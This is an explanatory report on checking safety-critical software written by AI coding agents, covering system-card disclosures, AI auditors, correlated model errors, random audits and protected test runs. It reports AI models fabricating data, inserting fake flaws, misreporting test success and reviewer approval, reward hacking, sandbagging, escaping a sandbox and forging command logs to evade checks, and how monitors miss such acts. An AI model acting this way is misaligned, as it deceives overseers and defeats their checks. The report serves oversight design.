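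Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that ran its evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use this access to influence measurements of its own abilities. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

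Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant because it believed that models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also said it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards.

Critics reply that the second reason is circular, because the search for bad goals may have relied on software that the model had helped to repair. The company would also have found no evidence if a model had tampered with the tests successfully. According to the same card, Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, which makes the absence of evidence somewhat less reassuring.

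However, the card also draws on reports from the model's use inside the company and on tests by outside groups, including AISI, so its evidence is not entirely circular. One outside group, Apollo Research, could not reach a firm conclusion because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

The automated tests also could no longer settle the main question about the model's ability to do AI research, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out a higher level of risk. Anthropic based its decision mostly on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The high scores are some evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform to look weak, though a survey of the developer's own staff is not independent evidence either.

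The first reason doesn't depend on the repaired software, so it isn't circular. But it is a general presumption that a certain kind of model is safe, and the Nimrod's engineers made a similar presumption about an aircraft with a long record. Such a record is evidence, but it becomes dangerous when people use it as a reason not to look closely at the next case.

Neither reason covers ordinary mistakes either. A model with no hidden goals can still repair a test incorrectly or misread its output, as the coding agents in the study by Yang and colleagues often did. Evaluations can also easily go wrong without sabotage, and Anthropic reported an example in a later card. In earlier cards, the security firm Gray Swan had labelled some test runs of Claude models as "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning, but a default setting had changed and the models had been reasoning all along.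 Gray Swan found the error itself.

Running the repaired software on an older model with known scores would catch many such errors. This check would be less useful against deliberate tampering, because altered software could behave normally for every model but one.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later one. This seems a fair reading of the disclosure. The arrangement may well have done no harm in February, but Anthropic's reasons for it get weaker as models get better at hiding what they do.

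### What later system cards disclose

Anthropic has since given its models a formal role in reviewing the cards. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the April card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company gave another of its models, Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to relevant internal discussions. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented the findings or left out important concerns, and printed its full answer.

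Mythos Preview wrote that the section was a fair summary but that some of its opening points were milder than the detailed findings. It also wrote that the staff had worked "under real time pressure" and would have liked more time to explain some results, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models.

These criticisms are more informative than the praise, since a reviewer biased towards its maker would be less likely to make them. Mythos Preview compared a summary with the discussions behind it, so it could tell if the summary was misleading, but it would have been less able to catch an error that both the staff and their tests had missed.

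In one of those unexplained results, Opus 4.7 became somewhat more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal signals that it was in a test, and the increase was slightly larger than in earlier models. In some of these runs it made up data, and in others it failed to find security flaws in a program and inserted fake ones. Anthropic considered the effect modest but "moderately concerning", because some of the model's honesty might depend on conditions that resemble a test.

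The card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, again included a review by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 also summarised training records and scored some of the tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that these scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases.

By September, Anthropic had direct evidence that its own tests could miss problems. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught several recent incidents. In one, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment that confines it during a test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity. Other incidents, which occurred during cybersecurity tests, led the company to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

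These incidents involved later models and don't show that Opus 4.6 had hidden goals, but they weaken the argument that a risk is small because internal tests found no sign of it. Anthropic now lists some of its blind spots, such as limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. The September card still has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment".

Outsiders can check only part of what these cards contain. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares an earlier 2026 card with four of its predecessors and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they relied on private test software, unpublished methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use.

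The reviewers also found unfavorable results under reassuring headlines, much as Mythos Preview had in April. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks, but the card gave this result little prominence. Simula found similar problems in the other companies' cards, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than those companies in some areas, such as comparisons with competitors' models.

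## Whether a second AI agent or a human reviewer restores independence

Anthropic uses Claude models to review its assessments of other Claude models. A company building the infusion pump could similarly have a second agent check the first one's documents. The independence grades in certification standards aren't enough to determine whether this would help, because two agents with different managers can still misread the same requirement. The benefit depends on what the agents share and how often they make the same mistake.

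### What two agents can share

| What the agents share | Does a fresh session remove it? | Does a different prompt remove it? | Does another company's model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets) | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Partly, because companies train on much of the same public text |
| Context (the conversation and files the model has in front of it) | Yes, unless someone copies it over | No | Yes, unless someone copies it over |
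| Instructions | No, if the prompt stays the same | Partly, because both agents still work from the same requirement | No, if the prompt stays the same |
| Tools | No | No | Usually not |
| The operator's incentives | No | No | No, if the same company runs both agents |

Suppose the pump's agent misread the requirement, wrote "blockage means alarm" in its notes, and kept relying on them. A fresh session without the notes might read the requirement correctly. If the misreading comes from the model's training, another copy of the model would probably repeat it. If the requirement's wording is confusing, a person or a model from another company could make the same mistake.

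A reviewer can also regain context from the author's explanations. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases, such as requests to deploy a model that had done poorly for one group of customers. The evidence in each case fell just short of what the policy required. An AI auditor gave a private verdict, the agent under audit usually replied, and the auditor then gave a final verdict. In 12% of cases, the auditor changed its verdict to "compliant" although the reply contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%. In 25 cases where the agent could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none.

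The same article mentions a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where environmental auditors' reports became less reliable when the firms under audit chose and paid them. A developer's training rewards can also distort an AI auditor's findings, even though the AI doesn't depend on clients for work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditing model for each concerning result. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They kept false alarms low only by also training it on audits of models that had nothing wrong with them.

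In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, one Claude model questioned Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated sessions and another scored its behaviour. Critics object that the evaluators came largely from Opus 4.8's own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Two outside organisations, AISI and Andon Labs, also tested the model, although some of AISI's tests used Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic had published. The objection makes agreement among the Claude evaluators weaker evidence that Opus 4.8 is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is unsafe.

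### How often different models make the same mistake

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents. They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to five agent systems running 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify, and 48 did.

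On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Some of the shared failures involved programs written in different languages by different agent systems. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. So correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion without removing it. But a vote works only if most of the programs are right, and the pump's requirement could cause most of them to be wrong.

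Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case where two models check the same claim. If the models accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both accept a false claim) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

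This is the same covariance formula that Littlewood and Miller used for separately written programs, with the covariance expressed as a correlation. It shows why a more accurate checker can help as much as a more different one. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36:

| Pair | Share of false claims that both accept |
|---|---|
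| Same family, each accepts 20%, correlation 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Checker from another family, correlation 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Checker from the same family that accepts only 15%, correlation 0.36 | 8.1% |
| Independent errors, each accepts 20% | 4.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models using five collections of true and false statements. They measured correlations with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a statement as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

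Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so the company that made a checker is a poor guide to how good it is. Replacing the Claude models that evaluated Opus 4.8 with another company's models might have helped a lot or hardly at all, and the only way to find out would be to test the particular pair.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An assessor asks both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "this test checks that the motor stops" and "this test does not check that the motor stops". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both statements, they have made the same error. But this method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

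Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

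9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would supply no more than about 2.6 independent votes. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the answers had been independent. Some questions were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap in accuracy. Nine approvals of a safety case may therefore give an assessor little more assurance than two.

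*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used to judge other models' answers overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. The error then passes review, just as faulty code passes a test based on its author's misreading.

### Whether models go easy on their own work

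A model could also recognise its own work and judge it too kindly, which auditors would call a self-review threat. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. They compared ratings given in a fresh session with ratings of the same work given in the conversation that produced it.

In the test of code repairs, the chance that a randomly chosen working repair scored higher than a randomly chosen faulty one (the AUROC) was 0.99 when the ratings came from fresh sessions. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its repair later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same answer as the repair. The bias mostly raised the scores of faulty code.

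In another test, comments hidden in the files led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve this code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias, so removing the author's name from a file would do little to reduce it. Moving the review to a new session reduces it much more. The bias was weaker when models rated work by others, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well it will judge its own actions. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

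Models may also prefer their own work when they choose between alternatives. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own output and linked this ability to a preference for that output. Such a preference would be a serious problem for an agent deciding whether a person's correction improves its safety case.

Models may appear to prefer their own code because they prefer its style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to choose between two solutions to short programming problems. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description at the top of a function), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 84% of the time. Haiku writes docstrings itself, which could suggest self-preference, but it also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when two other models had written the code. After the researchers removed differences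 in style, no preference was statistically significant.

An assessor could therefore reduce this bias by putting both versions into a standard format before asking a model to compare them. This would not correct a shared misreading, because that error is unrelated to style.

### What a second review finds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Opus 4.6 then reviewed them in the original session and in fresh ones, and three models from other companies reviewed them too.

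Song found that moving the review to a fresh session made no significant difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results of Khullar and colleagues, but Song asked models to find errors, while Khullar and colleagues asked them to rate work. A model may list faults in its own work and still rate it too highly.

A second review caught more new errors when it came from another company's model. One fresh Opus 4.6 session found 56 of the 150 errors. A second fresh session raised the total to 64, while a review by GPT-5.4 raised it to 85.

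| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice (on 29 of the 30 pieces) | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (on the same 29 pieces) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so its advantage over two Opus 4.6 reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. A weaker model from another company was no better than the author's own model. On code alone, fresh Opus 4.6 sessions had the highest combined score for precision and recall.

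In every condition Song compared, the reviewers found only 14% to 21% of missing functions. The pump's missing stop command is an error of this type.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Different runs of the same review varied widely, and the comparison above uses one of the better runs. A program matched findings to errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Song also excluded one run of the original model's reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the record files. Those findings might not have been genuine model output, so the study itself encountered the problem of an agent writing records about its own work.

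The benefit of self-review can also vary by model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Claude took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on its first draft and may already have caught most of the errors it could find.

Some reviewers miss few bugs but reject a lot of good code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 models reviewed correct and faulty chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A model that missed 3.5% of faulty designs and rejected 59% of correct ones would be about 12 times as likely to approve a correct design as a faulty one. But it would be only about 1.6 times as likely to reject a faulty design as a correct one, so developers would soon learn to ignore its rejections.

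The assessor should also get the second agent's verdict directly from that agent, because the agent that wrote the code may misreport it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found agents that falsely claimed a review agent had approved their work.

### What a 98% detection rate means when misconduct is rare

*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a November 2026 news item from OpenTools, reported that AI auditors caught about 98% of "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to get a good score. The auditors also raised about three false alarms for every two real catches.

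The study behind the news item appears to be *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Hall and Thompson gave five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, agent logs and asked them to find misconduct. With the detection threshold set to flag 5% of innocent runs, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task.

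The logs came from METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models. METR's own best monitors had caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at the same rate of false alarms. The collection contains only 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking, so a detection rate near 98% rests on few examples. METR produced most of the sandbagging by instructing a model to sabotage its work and then editing the instruction out of the log, so real sabotage could be subtler.

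The monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent had to make a program faster and instead altered the computer's clock so that the program appeared to take a thousandth of the time. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers.

How many alarms are real depends on how common misconduct is. The table assumes 10,000 runs, 98% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate.

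| Runs with misconduct | Real catches | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

At these rates, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches would imply that about 3% of runs involved misconduct. METR warns that the mix of runs in its collection doesn't show how often misconduct happens in practice. Zhang's study gives a better idea, because it found that about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% a severe attempt to evade monitoring. Both rates are much lower than the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, partly because Zhang's figures cover only severe cases. FaithDetector's task, finding any unfaithful claim, is therefore easier than an auditor's task of finding rare misconduct.

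In the 2% row, a person who read only the 686 flagged runs would see 196 of the 200 bad ones. That saves a lot of reading, even though most of the alarms are false. But an alarm raises the probability that a particular agent misbehaved only from 2% to 29%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to conclude that it did. A company with a million runs would have 68,600 flagged runs to read. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) conclude from a model of regulators and firms that false alarms matter as much as detection when there are too few people to review what an AI flags.

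Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Anyone making such an estimate has to subtract the expected false alarms. If 6.86% of runs trigger an alarm, the rates above imply that 2% involve misconduct. But if the false-alarm rate were actually 6% instead of 5%, the same alarm rate would imply only 0.9%. A company would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own agents' work.

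METR had to rely on AI auditors in August 2026, when it investigated how agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were about 1,300 logs, some millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and the analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have worked if the AI auditors had been deceptive.

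### Why a person should sign, and what a signature is worth

The first argument for human sign-off is accountability. A person who approves the pump's documents can lose their job or licence, and a court can question them about what they checked, so they have a reason to look closely and refuse approval if they find problems. An AI agent faces none of these consequences. A named signatory also makes it harder for a company to blame its software when something goes wrong.

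People may also make different mistakes from models. In Kohli's study, human annotators provided the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes on the task where the nine models provided 2.2. However, the same annotators also determined what counted as an error.

Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, describes a survey in which compliance teams that skip checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This is some evidence that checking matters, but it doesn't show that the missing checks caused the fines, because teams that skip them may be careless in other ways.

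The main objection is that people tend to trust a machine's output too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed some of its wrong advice, even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

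That experiment is old and did not involve documents, but reviewers of AI work describe similar pressures. METR's investigators wrote that their impressions were probably influenced by the biases of the agents that analysed the logs for them. People interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues often read only part of a specification or left the review to agents. If a reviewer signs hundreds of pages that nobody could read in the time allowed, the signature mainly determines who is blamed if something goes wrong.

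Even careful reading may not be enough to detect sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had 90 minutes to decide whether an agent had sabotaged a research project. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. At one threshold, they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly suspected 31% of the honest work, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Reviewing the 686 flagged runs in the example above at 90 minutes each would also take more than 1,000 hours.

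People do better on some tasks with a model's help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites 2024 work in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people. The models also invented bugs, but a person and a model together invented fewer than the model alone. This suggests having a model propose faults and a person confirm them, since a person can check a specific fault much faster than they can search a whole project for faults.

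Finding deliberate sabotage in a long log is also much harder than spotting the pump's fault, which would only require comparing one requirement with one test. To limit automation bias, the reviewer could write down what the test checks before seeing what the agent claims it checks. But a large matrix has too many rows for anyone to do this for every one.

### How many trace links to check

A reviewer can check a random sample of the links instead. Let *f* be the share of links that are false. Each randomly chosen link is correct with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that all *n* links in the sample are correct is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one false link, this must be no more than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

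*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 5% of the links are false, *n* is 58.4, so the reviewer needs to check 59 links. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every false link. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, 2.5% of the links are both false and recognisable, and the reviewer needs to check 119.

| Share of links that are false | Sample size if the reviewer recognises all of them | Sample size if the reviewer recognises half |
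|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Once a matrix has thousands of rows, its size hardly affects how many links the reviewer needs to check. In a small matrix, the reviewer can check slightly fewer. For example, checking 51 links is enough for a matrix of 200 links, 10 of which are false.

If a reviewer who recognises every false link checks 59 links and finds no false ones, that is good evidence that fewer than 5% are false. A matrix of 2,000 links could still contain dozens of false ones. If the reviewer finds a false link, there are probably others, so the author needs to recheck the whole matrix rather than correct only that row. The reviewer then needs to draw a new sample.

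The calculation works only if the reviewer draws the sample after the author can no longer change the matrix. An agent that knew in advance which 59 rows the reviewer would read could check those rows carefully and leave the rest as they are, even without intending to deceive. The sample would then be clean, but it would no longer represent the other rows. The same could happen if the agent could edit the matrix after the draw, or predict the draw because the reviewer always picks every twentieth row.

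Selecting rows at random after the matrix is fixed also protects against an agent that tries to deceive the reviewer. The agent can't hide false links in rows it knows won't be checked, because every row is equally likely to be sampled. It can still make false links harder to recognise, so the reviewer has to check more rows.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) reach a similar conclusion about deterrence. In their economic model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance what the auditor will check. They point out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident expected a check on their methods and looked for ways to defeat it. Some found ways to make a record of their commands appear to show different actions. The reviewer therefore also needs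 to keep the code, tests and logs behind the matrix out of the agent's reach.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous error. If the blocked-line row were the only false link among 2,000, a random sample of 59 would include it about 3% of the time. The reviewer should therefore read every row for any requirement whose failure could seriously injure a patient, and sample the rest.

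## Evidence that can be checked without trusting its author

Reading trace links takes time, and a reviewer can misread a requirement just as the evidence's author did. Some checks give the same answer whoever wrote the evidence, which leaves assessors more time for the judgements that only people can make. Aviation engineers have relied on such checks for decades because they often use tools they can't fully trust.

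### Qualifying a tool or verifying its output

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers the choice between qualifying a software tool and verifying its output. FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) is an informal paper from a user group of the bodies that publish both documents. It explains that a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required process and nobody verifies its output. Typical projects don't qualify their compiler, for example, because they test the compiled program.

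The effort of qualification depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, which Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as a program that turns diagrams into code. These tools can insert errors.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that can only miss errors, but whose results the developer also uses to justify skipping other checks.
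- Criterion 3 covers tools that can only miss errors and whose results count only for the item they check. One example is a program that compares code with a coding standard.

The criterion and the software's level (A is the most critical) determine the tool qualification level (TQL). The table combines the levels that Rapita Systems and Pothon give.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
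| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives, but a TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14 and needs no evidence about how it was built. A coverage tool normally falls under criterion 3. Its users write down what it must do and test it in the setting where they will use it. They can run it on small programs whose coverage they have worked out by hand. If its figures match theirs, they have good reason to expect the same version to stay accurate.

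A language model that writes Level A code would need qualification at TQL-1 if nobody verified the code. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the tool's requirements have to describe everything it does, and nobody could write such requirements for a general-purpose model. In a second paper, FAS adds that at these levels the tools used to build or verify the tool also need qualification, unless someone verifies their output. For a language model, that could include the software used to train it.

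Qualification also applies to one project and one version of a tool, so a team would have to start again whenever the model changed.

A model that only wrote tests couldn't insert errors into the product, so it might need only TQL-5. But its users would still have to state what it does and show that it does it, which is hard when the same model can write a good test for a requirement on one run and a poor one on the next. For coding agents, verifying the output is therefore more realistic than qualifying the agent.

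### How NASA checked code from an untrusted generator

NASA faced a similar problem with programs that turn engineers' models of spacecraft navigation into code. Denney and Fischer, in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software*, describe AutoCert, a tool that ignores how the generator works and checks each generated program separately. It works in four steps:

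1. Engineers write formal requirements and assumptions. One requirement might be that an output represents a rotation from one coordinate system to another.
2. AutoCert searches the code for familiar patterns and adds annotations, which are claims about what each part computes.
3. A separate program turns the annotated code into logical statements, and automated provers try to prove them.
4. AutoCert writes a report in ordinary English that links each requirement to the code and to the assumptions behind the proof.

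Only the third step has to be trustworthy. If the second step adds a wrong annotation, the provers should fail to prove something, and the engineers will see the gap.

The trace links this process produces are much stronger evidence than links based on names. In one of NASA's programs, a variable called `sin_theta` held a speed because the generator had reused an old name. A tool that matched words could easily link that line of code to the wrong requirement, whereas AutoCert works from the calculation itself.

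The report also restates the formal requirements in words, so reviewers can check whether formalising them changed their meaning. It lists any assumptions that no proof used. In an early trial, one reviewer tried to trace code by hand and gave up after four hours. The same reviewer found a second set of code easier to trace with the report, but wanted better links from code to concepts. A trial with one person is very weak evidence about how much time the method saves.

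AutoCert depends on generators producing the same kind of code repeatedly. An AI agent's code varies more, so fixed patterns would match less of it. But the agent could write the annotations itself, because nobody needs to trust that step.

### A protected test run

Test results are the easiest output to verify, because anyone with the code and the tests can run them again. The rerun has to happen somewhere the agent can't influence:

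1. The agent hands in a version of the source code. The service that will run the tests calculates its digest, a fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
2. The service starts a clean machine, with no files or settings left over from the agent's session.
3. It fetches the tests, the test runner and the coverage tool from a store that the agent can't write to. The settings, such as which files to measure, come from the same place.
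4. It runs the tests and records which ones started, passed and failed. A script can recompute the traceability matrix at the same time.
5. It signs the results together with the digest, using a secret key that the code under test can't read.

An assessor can later check the signature and compare the digest with the delivered software. The comparison would have exposed the broken car-system file described by Cheng and colleagues, because the delivered file differed from the version the tools had approved.

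Even then, the agent's code runs on the same machine as the tests and can interfere with them by accident. Gao describes a small model that edited a function in Django and used a name it hadn't imported. The test runner called that function while starting up, so it crashed before it reached either of the two requested tests. The agent still claimed to have fixed the bug. A service should therefore compare the test results with a list of expected tests, and treat any test that never started as not passed.

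### What provenance and attestations establish

SLSA is a specification for recording how a software package came to exist. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of who built the package, by what process and from what source | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| L2 | A hosted service writes and signs the record | Changes after the build |
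| L3 | The service also isolates runs from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Changes during the build |

SLSA's levels were designed for building packages, but the same distinctions apply to test runs. An agent that runs unit tests in its own workspace is at L0. If it also saves a log, the result resembles L1, where SLSA calls the record "trivial to bypass or forge".

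At L2, forging the record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. L2 relies partly on deterring attackers who might lose their jobs if caught. That threat doesn't deter an AI agent, so L3 is a better level to aim for. Forging an L3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability that most adversaries couldn't exploit. L3 therefore protects strongly against a careless agent, but less so against one that is good at breaking into computers.

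SLSA version 1.2 also has a track for source code that covers the code's history. This helps an assessor find out whether an agent changed a requirement or a test before the run.

The in-toto project provides a common format for these records. It defines an attestation as authenticated metadata about a piece of software. For example, a build service could attest that certain tests passed on a certain version. Its test-result format has fields for the overall result, the configuration and the names of tests that passed, failed or gave warnings.

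The attestation for the infusion pump might record that the blocked-line test passed on the exact version of the code in the device. If the service is secure, the assessor can be confident that the test ran and that the record is accurate. But the test checks only the alarm, so the signature adds no evidence that the motor stops.

In Gans and Holden's model, random audits deter violations only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, so protected records matter there too. But an assessor learns little from a protected run, or from any rerun, if the tests are weak.

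### Held-out tests

An assessor has to look at the content of the tests to find out whether they are any good. One way is to use held-out tests, which someone else writes from the original requirements and keeps where the agent can't read them. The pump would need only one such test, which would block the line, wait 2 seconds and measure whether the motor is turning.

Held-out tests lose some of their value once the agent learns which ones it failed, because it can then change the code to pass them without fixing the wider problem. The assessor therefore needs some new tests for the next round. Whoever writes the tests can also misread a requirement, particularly if the writer is another copy of the same model, so a person should write the tests for the most dangerous hazards.

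*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compares agents' own tests with the benchmark's held-out tests on 271 repair tasks. The researchers made 1,962 small changes to agent-written code, each meant to break something. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of these faults, and the held-out tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught some faults (5.2% of the total) that both the held-out tests and the projects' earlier tests missed, so it is worth running the agents' tests as well as the held-out ones.

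Held-out tests can also have large gaps. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large software systems, the original held-out tests caught 1,031 of 1,688 seeded faults (61%). Two AI agents then wrote more tests, and the researchers rejected any that depended on names the task description didn't mention. The combined set caught 1,620 (96%). It would probably catch a smaller share of new faults, because the agents wrote many of the extra tests to catch these particular ones.

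### Seeded faults

The second way to examine the tests is to put faults into the software and see whether the tests detect them. This works like mutation testing, except that the assessor chooses the faults and can base them on the requirements.

Suppose an assessor makes 20 copies of the pump's software and puts one fault in each, such as a wrong dose limit or a sensor reading that the code ignores. The agent's tests fail on 13 copies and pass on seven, so they catch 65% of the seeded faults. If real faults are equally easy to catch, and correct code passes 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is:

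0.99 / 0.35 ≈ 2.8

A pass would then raise an assessor's belief that a requirement is met from 80% to 92%. But twenty faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, which would put the assessor's belief anywhere from 87% to 96%. With 200 faults and 130 caught, the interval would shrink to between 58% and 71%.

The same figures can be used to estimate how many real faults remain. If the tests found six real faults during development, and they catch 65% of such faults, there were probably about nine in total (6 / 0.65), so about three would remain.

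This calculation fails if the seeded faults are easier to find than the real ones. To make their seeded faults precise, Egashira and colleagues aimed each one at a single requirement, confirmed that a known test caught it, and discarded it if it also broke more than 20% of the other tests. Adjusting the faults raised the share caught only by the intended test from 32% to 73%.

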